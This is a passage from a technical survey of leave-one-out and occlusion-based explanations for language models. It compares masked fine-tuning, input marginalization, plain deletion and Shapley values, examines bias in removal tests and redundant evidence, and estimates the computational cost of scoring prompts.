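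The training also changed how well explanations performed on removal tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the standard model's confidence by 52.0 points on average but the retrained model's by only 36.3. Hase and colleagues conclude that scores on these tests are easier to inflate when the inputs are unfamiliar. The retrained model's drop may also be smaller because a model that has to give the original label when 95% of the text is gone learns to use whatever is left, so removing the best evidence should lower its confidence less.

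In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed a similar method called masked fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the tokens with mask tokens. They found no loss of accuracy on intact texts with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

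Ordinary fine-tuning is not enough, as a test on fully masked input shows. When every token is a mask, a classifier should do about as well as one that always picks the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, while models with masked fine-tuning matched that baseline.

Madsen and colleagues then tested which explanations best identified the words their models relied on. They masked the 10% of tokens an explanation ranked highest, recomputed the explanation on the rest, masked the next 10%, and continued until they had masked every token. They measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for masking random tokens, so zero is no better than chance. The table gives results for signed importance scores and for absolute ones, which ignore the sign.

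| Explanation | SST-2 (film reviews) | bAbI-2 (questions about invented stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient, absolute | 12.2 | 28.5 |

On film reviews, leave-one-out did clearly better than the other methods when scores kept their sign, and slightly better when only absolute values were used. On bAbI-2 it tied with integrated gradients. Keeping the sign mattered more than the choice between these two methods, since removing it lowered leave-one-out's result on SST-2 by 35 points.

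These numbers don't establish that masked fine-tuning made leave-one-out more faithful. Madsen and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid for models that cannot handle masks. The test also removes words by masking them, as leave-one-out does, which gives leave-one-out an advantage over gradients.

Both training methods have to be applied before anyone asks for an explanation. A company can't use them on a model it doesn't control, and if it retrains its own model, the explanations describe the new model. Madsen and colleagues worked only with encoders. For decoder models, they suggest saying in the prompt that parts of the text may have been redacted, which requires no training. Training on occluded texts may also make explanations more stable when someone edits the input.

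### Averaging over words that would fit

The other remedy leaves the model alone and makes the occluded text look normal. Two groups proposed it independently in 2020, Kim and colleagues under the name input marginalization and Harbecke and Alt under the name OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. A language model proposes words that could stand in the gap, the classifier scores the text with each one, and the software averages the results, giving likelier words more weight:

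$$f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w})$$

Here x_{i→w} is the text with word i replaced by w, and p(w | x∖i) is the language model's probability for w given the rest of the text. The average replaces the output on the occluded text in the leave-one-out formula.

Suppose the missing word is "filthy", and the language model proposes five words:

| Word in the gap | Probability of the word | Classifier's probability of "negative" |
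|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| small | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| dirty | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| filthy | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The weighted average is 0.60. The full text gets 0.92, so "filthy" scores 0.32, about half the 0.61 it scored under plain deletion. Deletion measures how much the output drops when the word is removed, while comparison with the average measures how much more the word supports the label than a typical word in that position would. Several typical words in this position are also complaints, which lowers the score for "filthy".

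Input marginalization can reveal effects that other replacements miss. Kim and colleagues looked at reviews in which "bit" softened "disappointing". Input marginalization gave "bit" a negative score for the label "negative", because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Replacing "bit" with a padding token did not reveal this softening effect.

Kim and colleagues compare log-odds and include every word to which BERT assigns a probability of at least 0.001%, an average of 791 words per position from a vocabulary of 30,522. The resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Harbecke and Alt compare probabilities and draw 100 words at random from BERT's predictions. Both methods require a separate model call for each distinct word.

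Harbecke and Alt illustrate the effect of sampling with the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which RoBERTa correctly labelled negative. Deleting "forced" or replacing it with the unknown-word token gave it little importance. Among BERT's replacements, "familiar", "cold" and "old" left the probability of "negative" at about 1, while "warm", "nice" and "beautiful" reduced it to less than 0.001. On average, the label depended heavily on the word in that position. They also report the spread of these outputs as a separate score, which measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position regardless of the actual word.

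Their scores correlated only moderately with those from plain deletion, at 0.60 on a task like SNLI, 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.25 on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for CoLA makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what the classifier is trained to detect. A low correlation shows that the two methods differ but doesn't show which is right.

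The average also depends on the language model. In one film review, BERT's proposals gave the word "film" a score of 0.256, even though the word doesn't indicate whether the film was good. After Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score fell to 0.007. Harbecke and Alt add that a language model can produce sentences that are grammatical but make no sense for the task, and sometimes produces ungrammatical ones.

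As evidence that their method, input marginalization, is more accurate, Kim and colleagues report that it gave words annotators had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when padding tokens were used. In a second test, on 700 SST-2 sentences, they replaced the top-ranked words one after another with words from BERT, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability. A smaller area means the explanation found words that mattered more. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for the padding token, and the comparison did not include plain deletion.

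### The case for plain deletion

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) added it in *Double Trouble* and got a different answer. They ran two versions of the removal test, one deleting the top-ranked words and the other replacing them with words from BERT. Lower scores are better in both versions.

| Task and test | Plain deletion | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
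| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.473 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.251 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.282 |

e-SNLI is SNLI with explanations added by human annotators. Plain deletion ranked first and input marginalization last whenever the test deleted words, but input marginalization ranked first whenever the test replaced them with BERT's words. Each method did best on the test that removed words the same way it did, so neither result shows which explanation is more faithful. The same bias affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the standard measures from ERASER, when software computes them by deleting words.

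Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests that rely less on a particular replacement. In one, they used each method to rank the words in every SST-2 text, deleted the top 10%, trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. If a method has found the useful words, the new classifiers should do badly. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when plain deletion ranked the words and to 76.2% when input marginalization did, compared with 89.2% when random words were deleted. Plain deletion's small advantage was statistically significant, but the difference was not significant when more words were removed or when BERT filled the gaps.

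Plain deletion also agreed better with the words human annotators had highlighted. On MultiRC, which has questions about passages of roughly 300 tokens, agreement was 0.23 for deletion and 0.09 for input marginalization, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence that deletion's explanations are more plausible to people, but not that they are more faithful to the model.

#### Predictable words score close to zero

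Pham and colleagues' more basic objection follows from the formula. When the replacement is the original word, the text doesn't change, so that term adds nothing to the score. If the language model gives the original word probability p, the other words together have probability 1 − p. None of them can lower the classifier's output by more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1 − p.

In the film review phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word's score can't be higher than 0.021, even for a classifier that bases its whole decision on it. Many words are easy for BERT to predict. Its first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST (the collection behind SST-2), 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. When it guessed correctly, it gave the word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. At those averages, the score could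 be at most 0.19.

This limit applies to scores in probabilities, not to the log-odds that Kim and colleagues use, but Pham and colleagues found the problem with log-odds too. They replaced the weights in the last layer of their classifiers with random numbers, which should change an explanation drastically. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed close to zero all three times. Across SST-2, 62% of the scores from input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% from plain deletion.

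Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. Harbecke and Alt describe it as the value of the information a word adds to its context, and a word that anyone could guess adds almost none. But the score would mislead someone who wants to know which words the classifier used, because a classifier can rely on a word that BERT could have guessed. Excluding the original word from the average would not solve the problem because, as Pham and colleagues note, if BERT is nearly certain of "stepping", every other word is implausible there, and the occluded texts are out-of-distribution again.

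#### How much a single deletion disturbs a classifier

Pham and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when one word is missing, and compared this with LIME, which removes about half the words at a time:

| Fall in accuracy, in points | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced with BERT's words | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

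Deleting one word lowers the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, compared with 16 to 26 for LIME's deletions. Using a natural replacement instead of deleting the word makes the drop only slightly smaller. Pham and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out does not have much need for realistic occluded texts. If unfamiliar input were badly disrupting these classifiers, their accuracy should have dropped further.

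This is good evidence that a single deletion rarely changes the label for the wrong reason, but weaker evidence that it does not distort the scores, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. The padding token in "It's also, clearly, great fun" lowered the probability from 0.979 to 0.890, which would not have counted as an error but gave a comma a substantial score. The argument about seeds and priors also concerns what determines the output on an occluded text, which can be partly arbitrary even when the label is correct. SST-2 is also a lenient test, because its training data include thousands of phrases cut from longer sentences, so classifiers trained on it have already seen fragments.

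The worry is more serious for methods that remove many words, which seem to gain more from natural replacements. LIME's explanations improved on the retraining test when Pham and colleagues used BERT to replace the words it removed. After the 30% of words ranked highest were deleted, new classifiers reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME. Lower accuracy is better on this test because it suggests that the deleted words were more important.

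### When the replacement decides the verdict

The bias in removal tests also appears in decoder models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) looked for it in seven of them, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested explanations based on attention weights and gradients, not leave-one-out, but the test itself uses occlusion. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction remains. It then repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

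One study tried both deleting the tokens outside the explanation and replacing them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out those that give away a label. In "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", and the explanation beats 92% of random choices. Replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", and the same explanation beats 68%.

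Across seven models and four tasks, switching between deletion and borrowed tokens moved the attention explanation's win rate across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with borrowed tokens. Someone who ran only the deletion test would call this explanation faithful, even though it did worse than random with borrowed tokens. For Qwen on the same task, the win rates were nearly equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

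Neither replacement was consistently stricter. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but borrowed tokens gave higher rates on long film reviews for most models, perhaps because a long review with 80% of its words deleted barely resembles a review. Borrowed tokens preserve the text's length but make it incoherent, so they don't produce natural input either.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend running at least two replacements and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. The same advice applies to leave-one-out scores, where a word that ranks first under both deletion and another replacement is a safer finding than one that ranks first under deletion alone. The differences between replacements should usually be smaller for leave-one-out, because it removes one word rather than four-fifths of the text, as their test does.

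One argument against retraining the model on texts with words removed or replaced is that retraining tests whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle such texts. An auditor usually needs to know whether the explanation is faithful for the model in use.

Special tokens were a poor replacement for removed words in GPT-2. On 100 SST-2 texts, the win rate of the attention explanation was 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% with unknown-word tokens and 13.4% with padding tokens. GPT-2 was trained on ordinary text and never had to interpret either token. The finding that mask tokens disturb BERT very little therefore doesn't extend to decoder models, most of which have no mask token.

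### Letting a decoder model fill its own gap

Averaging over likely words is possible with a decoder too, and the model can supply the words itself. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for context attribution. For a response r to a prompt q, the score of prompt token i is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid q)}{\sum_w P(w \mid q_{\setminus i})\, P(r \mid q_{i \to w})}$$

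The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is its average probability over everything that could have appeared at position i.

The difficulty is that a decoder predicts each token only from those before it, while P(w | q∖i) must take account of the tokens on both sides of the gap. Shilpika and colleagues obtain it from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(w \mid q_{\setminus i}) \propto P(w \mid \text{tokens before}) \times P(\text{tokens after} \mid \text{tokens before}, w)$$

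In "The ... barked all night", many words could follow "The", but few of them make "barked all night" a likely continuation. Multiplying the probability of a word after "The" by the probability of "barked all night" after that word favours "dog". The model being explained can compute both probabilities, so there is no need for BERT, whose word probabilities may differ from that model's.

This method has the same problem with predictable words. If the model gives the actual token a probability of p from the rest of the prompt, the denominator is at least p times the numerator, so the score can't exceed log(1/p). For a token with a probability of 0.98, that is 0.02. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones the model could have predicted, which they regard as useful information about the model. GPT-2 and the similarly old GPT-Neo also gave near-zero scores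 to tokens they could not have predicted, which the researchers took as a sign that those models had learned the patterns of their training texts less well.

Negative scores can point to words worth changing. One prompt began with the label "Passage", followed by two sentences about NASA's Cassini probe and a question asking when it was launched. The version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters gave the right year, then rambled about declarative sentences. The second half of "Passage", which is a separate token, had a negative score, and the model favoured an ending that would fit "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model began its response with "The answer is 1997."

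Shilpika and colleagues compared their scores with ordinary occlusion, LIME and three other methods on six models and seven prompts, and theirs were the best or close to it in most cases. Seven prompts are too few for a firm ranking, and their deletion test replaces tokens rather than deleting them, which may favour a method that also works by replacement. The method requires the probabilities of all possible tokens, which commercial APIs don't provide. It also sums over the entire vocabulary for every token in the prompt, and they computed the scores on a supercomputer even though all eight models in the study had fewer than 2 billion parameters. They suggest restricting the sum to the most likely tokens, as Kim and colleagues did with BERT.

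## Repeated evidence and words that work together

Leave-one-out scores can mislead when two words supply the same evidence, or when each word matters only because the other is there. This can happen no matter how good the replacement for the removed word is.

### Two toy classifiers

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a probability of 1 of being negative if it contains "dull" or "boring", and 0 otherwise. The review is "The film was dull and boring". Deleting "dull" leaves "boring", so the output stays at 1 and "dull" scores 0. The word "boring" scores 0 for the same reason. Every word in the review has a score of 0, although the classifier gives the review a probability of 1 of being negative.

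A second classifier gives a probability of 1 if the review contains both "not" and "good", and 0 otherwise. In "The film was not good", deleting either word lowers the probability to 0, so each word gets a score of 1. The two scores add up to 2, which is twice the largest possible drop in probability.

| | "dull" or "boring" is enough | "not" and "good" are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
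| Output with only one of them | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values average each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. With the first classifier, whichever of "dull" and "boring" comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2. With the second classifier, the output rises only when the later of "not" and "good" is added, so each word again gets 1/2.

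The leave-one-out score shows whether losing a single word could change a decision. The Shapley values don't show this, since they are 1/2 in both reviews, but they do give each word's share of the whole prediction. The leave-one-out zeros for "dull" and "boring" would be badly misleading as a measure of that share.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, described the problem for models that use tabular data. If someone is asked for the value of "1 OR 1" with the first number hidden, the answer is still 1. The answer is also 1 if only the second number is hidden, so both numbers look irrelevant. They were criticising methods that hide one feature at a time, including the one Kononenko had published with Robnik-Šikonja in 2008.

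They also showed how Shapley values treat an interaction, which is two words' joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. "Dull" and "boring" each contribute 1 when added alone but only 1 together, so their interaction is −1. Shapley values split the interaction equally, which gives each word 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Leave-one-out assigns the whole interaction to each word, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. "Not" and "good" contribute nothing alone and have an interaction of 1, so leave-one-out gives each word 1.

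### How one word's score depends on another

The interaction also determines how much a word's score changes when another word disappears from the text. Write x∖i for the text without word i, x∖j for the text without word j, and x∖ij for the text without both. The score of word i is f(x) − f(x∖i) in the full text and f(x∖j) − f(x∖ij) once word j has gone. Subtracting the second from the first gives

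$$\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\bigr] - \bigl[f(x_{\setminus j}) - f(x_{\setminus ij})\bigr] = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) - f(x_{\setminus j}) + f(x_{\setminus ij})$$

The right-hand side is the interaction of i and j in this text. It equals the sum of their leave-one-out scores minus the drop from removing both words at once. Deleting word j therefore changes the score of word i by the size of this interaction.

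In the first toy case, "dull" scores 0 in the full review and 1 without "boring", a difference of −1. The right-hand side is also 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the second, "not" scores 1 in the full review and 0 without "good", a difference of 1. The right-hand side is also 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The identity holds for any model, as long as the scores refer to the same class and the word is removed in the same way each time. It applies when a person deletes the word before asking for an explanation. If an editor cuts "boring", the first classifier's confidence stays the same, but the score for "dull" rises from 0 to 1. This is one way a small edit can change a heatmap without changing the prediction. If two words don't interact, deleting one doesn't change the other's score.

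Whether two words interact can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a classifier starts at even odds and adds 3 to the log-odds of "negative" for "dull" and another 3 for "boring". The probability of "negative" is 0.5 with neither word, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both. On the probability scale, each word scores 0.045 when the other is present and 0.453 when the other is deleted. On the log-odds scale, each word scores 3 in either case, so the interaction is zero. The words look redundant on the probability scale only because a probability can't rise above 1.

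### One decisive word, or none

Brom (2026) found cases much like these toy examples in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an October audit of typed decision models. These models take a text and a list of options described in words, and return a probability for each option in a single run. Brom tested them on requests in Portuguese and English, each with five possible intents.

For Laya, the open-weight model in the audit, Brom ranked the words in each of 1,000 requests per language by leave-one-out score. Brom then deleted the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the chosen option. The table compares the area under the resulting probability curve with the area when words are deleted in random order. The area is smaller when the probability falls faster.

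| Version of Laya | Language | Leave-one-out order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 0.631 | 0.790 |
| Multilingual | Portuguese | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| Multilingual | English | 0.514 | 0.693 |
| English | English | 0.555 | 0.723 |

On average, the scores find words that matter, but individual requests differ greatly. The fine-tuned model classified "qual é a diferença horária entre a califórnia e nova york" (what is the time difference between California and New York) as a time conversion with a probability of 0.997. Deleting "horária", the word for "time" in "time difference", lowered that probability by 0.995. The area for this request was 0.05.

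The same model classified "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário" (notify me about the events in my calendar) as setting a calendar entry, with a probability of 0.9999. No single deletion changed the decision, and the area was 0.998. The model was almost equally confident in both decisions, so its confidence can't be used to tell which one depends on a single word.

Brom attributes the second result to redundant evidence, which is plausible, since "notificar", "eventos" and "calendário" all suggest the same intent. But an area of 0.998 means the probability hardly fell as more words were removed, and a model that barely used the text would produce the same curve. Brom's other results make this a real possibility. Given an empty text, the fine-tuned model chose the same intent as it did with the full request 41.9% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% before fine-tuning and 20% by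 chance. Without text, it usually chose whichever of the five intents had been most common in its training data.

Running the model once on an empty text helps distinguish repeated evidence from text the model barely uses. Brom recommends this check, which takes little compute. Scoring in log-odds also helps, because log-odds can still change a lot when the probability is close to 1.

Because the requests were short, Brom could also run the models on every subset of the words. Brom first cut requests of more than eight words into eight spans, so no request needed more than 256 runs, and the median was 64. From these runs, Brom computed exact Shapley values and compared their ranking with the leave-one-out ranking. Deleting words in Shapley order lowered the log-odds faster than leave-one-out order in all six comparisons. The gap was widest for Jev, a model available only through an API that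 rounds probabilities to two decimals. Because of the rounding, most single deletions produced a score of exactly zero, which left the leave-one-out ranking to chance.

Brom advises against using leave-one-out to rank words in short texts. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know which words support a decision together, since cumulative deletion tests this. It doesn't apply to single removals, where leave-one-out is the best ranking by construction, as Zhou and Shah (2022) note in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*.

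### The same fact in several places

Repetition is more common in long documents than in one-line requests. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about reports, papers and financial filings. These documents can repeat a fact, for example when a sentence restates a value from a chart. For 19.5% of the questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared in full outside the region that annotators had marked as the evidence. This was true of 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports.

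Yuan and colleagues then masked the evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly. Across four models, masking only the marked region left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, and masking every copy they had found left 20% to 53% correct. For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking one region would have suggested that the model didn't need the fact, even though masking every copy made the answer wrong. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers, and Yuan and colleagues chose cases in which a copy was present, so these figures describe what happens when evidence repeats and don't measure how often it does.

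Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one region tests whether that region is necessary, while removing every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. No pattern of removals can show which copy the model used, because if either copy is sufficient, the outputs are the same whichever one it used.

ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random deletions, split the credit among copies of a fact. The marked passage received about a third of the score that a passage with no copies received, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage would have. Splitting the credit avoids the zeros that leave-one-out gives, but it lowers each copy's rank. The marked passage ranked 13th on average when the fact had copies, compared with about third when the fact appeared only once.

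A similar caution applies to the written reasoning of language models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports a test that removed reasoning steps one at a time. At most 8.9% of the steps were critical for any of the four models tested, and none were for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More than 90% of the steps could therefore be removed individually, but this doesn't mean they could all be removed together, just as a review might be able to lose either "dull" or "boring" but not both.

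### Duplicated instructions and a conditional score

Prompts often contain the same instruction or passage more than once, and Sengupta and colleagues proposed a score, called RISE, that is meant to cope with this. For a prompt divided into units C₁ to Cₘ and a next-token prediction T, it is proportional to

$$I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

This is the conditional mutual information, the amount that unit i reveals about T to someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. RISE then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

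They tested it with GPT-2 on questions about short passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt, and compared explanations only where the answer stayed the same. The baselines were attention weights and perturbation, which removes units from the prompt and measures the effect.

| Method | Rank correlation between explanations (higher is more stable) | Splitting of credit between duplicates (lower is better) |
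|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Perturbation had the most stable rankings but split the most credit between duplicates. RISE did better than perturbation on splitting but worse than attention, and its rankings were the least stable. Sengupta and colleagues say the low stability is intended, because RISE moves credit away from repeated units. The figures for RISE in their appendix are much better, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.74 and splitting of 0.06 to 0.10, and are hard to reconcile with the main results.

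In another test, on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-unit-out got identical results on both measures. The test therefore provides no evidence that conditioning on the rest of the prompt improves on simply removing a unit.

The formula explains why it might not. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both get a RISE score of zero, since each is fully predictable from the other. Leave-one-out gives "dull" and "boring" zero for essentially the same reason. Sengupta and colleagues say that if two people give the same directions to a café and a third gives different ones, a good explanation should credit the first person and give the second almost nothing. RISE cannot rank the first above the second, so both would get zero. They also say that a safety instruction should be equally important whether it appears once or five times, but its RISE score would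 fall to zero as soon as it was repeated. Rescaling can make this worse by giving the credit to whatever is left, however small its effect.

Another objection to perturbation is that the question can receive most of the score, which doesn't help someone comparing passages. In one prompt, removing the question accounted for 0.92 of the total score and removing one passage for the remaining 0.08, while the instructions and the other two passages got nothing. The score isn't wrong, since an answer does depend on the question. To compare passages, the software can keep the question in place and score only the passages.

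A more promising idea in their appendix is to treat several units as a group and measure what the group adds to the rest of the prompt. If the group includes both copies of an instruction, they are removed together, so neither can make up for the other's absence.

### Removing several words at once

#### Phrases, pairs and known copies

Removing a phrase takes the least computation of any form of group removal and needs no more model calls than removing single words. The phrase "not good" gets one score of 1, instead of a score of 1 for each word. But repeated evidence is often far apart. In Yuan and colleagues' masking experiment, 56 of the 59 facts with copies had a copy on another page.

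Testing every pair of words finds redundancy between two words however far apart they are, and directly measures each pair's interaction. It takes n(n − 1)/2 extra model calls for a text of n words, which is 190 for 20 words and 4,950 for 100. Pair testing still fails on Zhou and Shah's example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", if any one of the three adjectives is enough for a positive label, because the third remains when two are removed. Testing every set of three takes another 1,140 calls for 20 words and 161,700 for 100.

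A test that needs fewer model calls compares a word's leave-one-out score with its effect when it is the only word in the text. It takes 2n + 2 calls, roughly twice as many as leave-one-out alone. "Dull" has an effect of 1 alone and a leave-one-out score of 0, which suggests redundancy, while "not" has an effect of 0 alone and a score of 1, which suggests that it works with another word. Brom tried this on a model trained to treat two invented words as interchangeable signals for one intent. The sign of the difference identified redundancy with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.773, where 1 is perfect. An index that averages each pair's interaction over subsets of the other words reached 0.901, and HEDGE, the method that splits texts into phrases, reached 0.889. One-word texts are also far more unusual inputs than texts with one word missing, so the test replaces one source of error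 with another.

If the copies of a fact are known, the software can remove them together. Yuan and colleagues automated the search with a model that writes down the fact in a region, looks for other places that may contain it and checks each one. For three models, masking the copies it confirmed lowered the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. Masking every copy that annotators had found lowered it to 20–24%. The search found only 55% of the pages with copies. Masking every block that contained a matching number or phrase was more thorough, but it covered three times the area. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of questions without copies, compared with 3.3% for the checked search.

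#### Repeated removal with rescoring

Another remedy is to remove the highest-scoring word, rescore the remaining words, and repeat. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Once "great" is masked, "liked" becomes the main evidence, and a ranking computed on the original text may not reflect that. They used rescoring in a test that retrains the model after each round of masking. On medical records, which repeat a lot of information, gradient explanations did better than random only with rescoring.

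Rescoring after every removal takes about n²/2 model calls, or 5,050 for 100 words. Rescoring after removing each tenth of the text reduces this to 550, but risks removing a word and its synonym in different rounds or missing when one replaces the other. The first step is also a weakness because words such as "dull" and "boring" can both start with a score of 0. The procedure then removes any word with a slightly positive score before them, and their scores reflect their importance only after it happens to remove one.

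#### Beam search

Beam search reduces that dependence on the first step by following several removal orders at once. Zhou and Shah use it as follows:

1. Try each word as the first to remove and keep the B best choices.
2. Extend each of these with every remaining word, and again keep the B best orders.
3. Continue until every word has a place, and use the best order as the ranking.

In the "dull or boring" review, removing any one word leaves the output unchanged. But if an order that starts with "dull" is kept, the second step tests removing "boring" as well, which brings the output to 0.

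Zhou and Shah compared word rankings on film review sentences by comprehensiveness, averaged over every number of deleted words. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, SHAP 0.612, LIME 0.682 and beam search 0.740. Beam search was bound to do well because it searched for the order with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The lead of SHAP and LIME over leave-one-out is more informative, because neither optimises comprehensiveness directly but both account for the effect of removing several words together.

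The number of model calls grows with B × n². With B = 10, a text of 20 tokens needs up to about 2,100 calls and one of 100 tokens up to about 50,000. Different orders often lead to the same occluded text, which needs only one run. In their later work on masked fine-tuning, Madsen and colleagues found the search infeasible on four datasets of long texts. Where they could run it, the search scored 56.4 on SST-2, compared with 51.6 for leave-one-out, and 41.1 on bAbI-2, compared with 40.2. Their test already included rescoring, which seems to have captured most of what the search could find.

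## How many model calls an explanation needs

Scoring a text of n units takes n + 1 model calls, but the amount of text the model has to process grows faster than that, because a longer text needs more calls and each call is longer too. With plain deletion of words, the full text has n words and each of the n occluded texts has n − 1. The total is

$$n + n(n-1) = n^2$$

Leave-one-out calls the model once on the full text and once with each word deleted. A 20-word sentence therefore takes 21 calls, in which the model processes 400 words in total. A 230-word review takes 231 calls and 52,900 words, so a text 11.5 times as long requires about 132 times as much processing. Replacing each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it keeps every text at full length, which raises the totals slightly, to 420 and 53,130 words.

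The computation for attention grows even faster. As Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva explain in *PLEX* (2025), a model computes attention scores for every pair of tokens. When a text doubles in length, the number of pairs quadruples and the explanation needs twice as many calls, so the total computation for attention scores rises about eightfold. For most classifiers, this is a small part of the total. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the computation on pairs is about a ninth as large as the rest. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reaches that ratio only when the prompt is roughly 12,000 tokens long.

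### Counting operations for a long prompt

In context attribution, the units are parts of a prompt and the model is usually much larger than BERT. Liu and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

$$2PT|C|(|C|-1)$$

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, |C| is the number of sources (the passages or sentences to be scored), and T is the number of tokens in each source. The formula uses the common rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Removing one source leaves T(|C| − 1) tokens, so one call takes 2PT(|C| − 1) operations, and there are |C| calls, one for each source removed.

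The formula leaves out the work on pairs of tokens, as well as the question and the response, which are usually short compared with the context. It also leaves out the call on the full prompt, because the model can compute the response's probability while generating it.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 sentences with 30 tokens each, the estimate is

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 30 \times 100 \times 99 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{16}$$

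Processing the full prompt once takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, so scoring every sentence takes 99 times as much computation as that.

T|C| is simply the length of the prompt, so for a given prompt the cost is proportional to |C| − 1. The size of the units then makes an enormous difference, as these figures for the same 3,000-token prompt show:

| Unit | Occluded prompts | Operations |
|---|---|---|
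| Paragraph of 300 tokens | 10 | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sentence of 30 tokens | 100 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Single token | 3,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Liu and colleagues also measured running times. On HotpotQA, where the average prompt had 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens, generating a response took 18 GPU-seconds (18 seconds of work by one graphics processor, or 4.5 seconds by four). Their speed comparisons imply that computing exact leave-one-out scores took roughly ten times as long, or about three GPU-minutes per response.

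### Computation, waiting time and price

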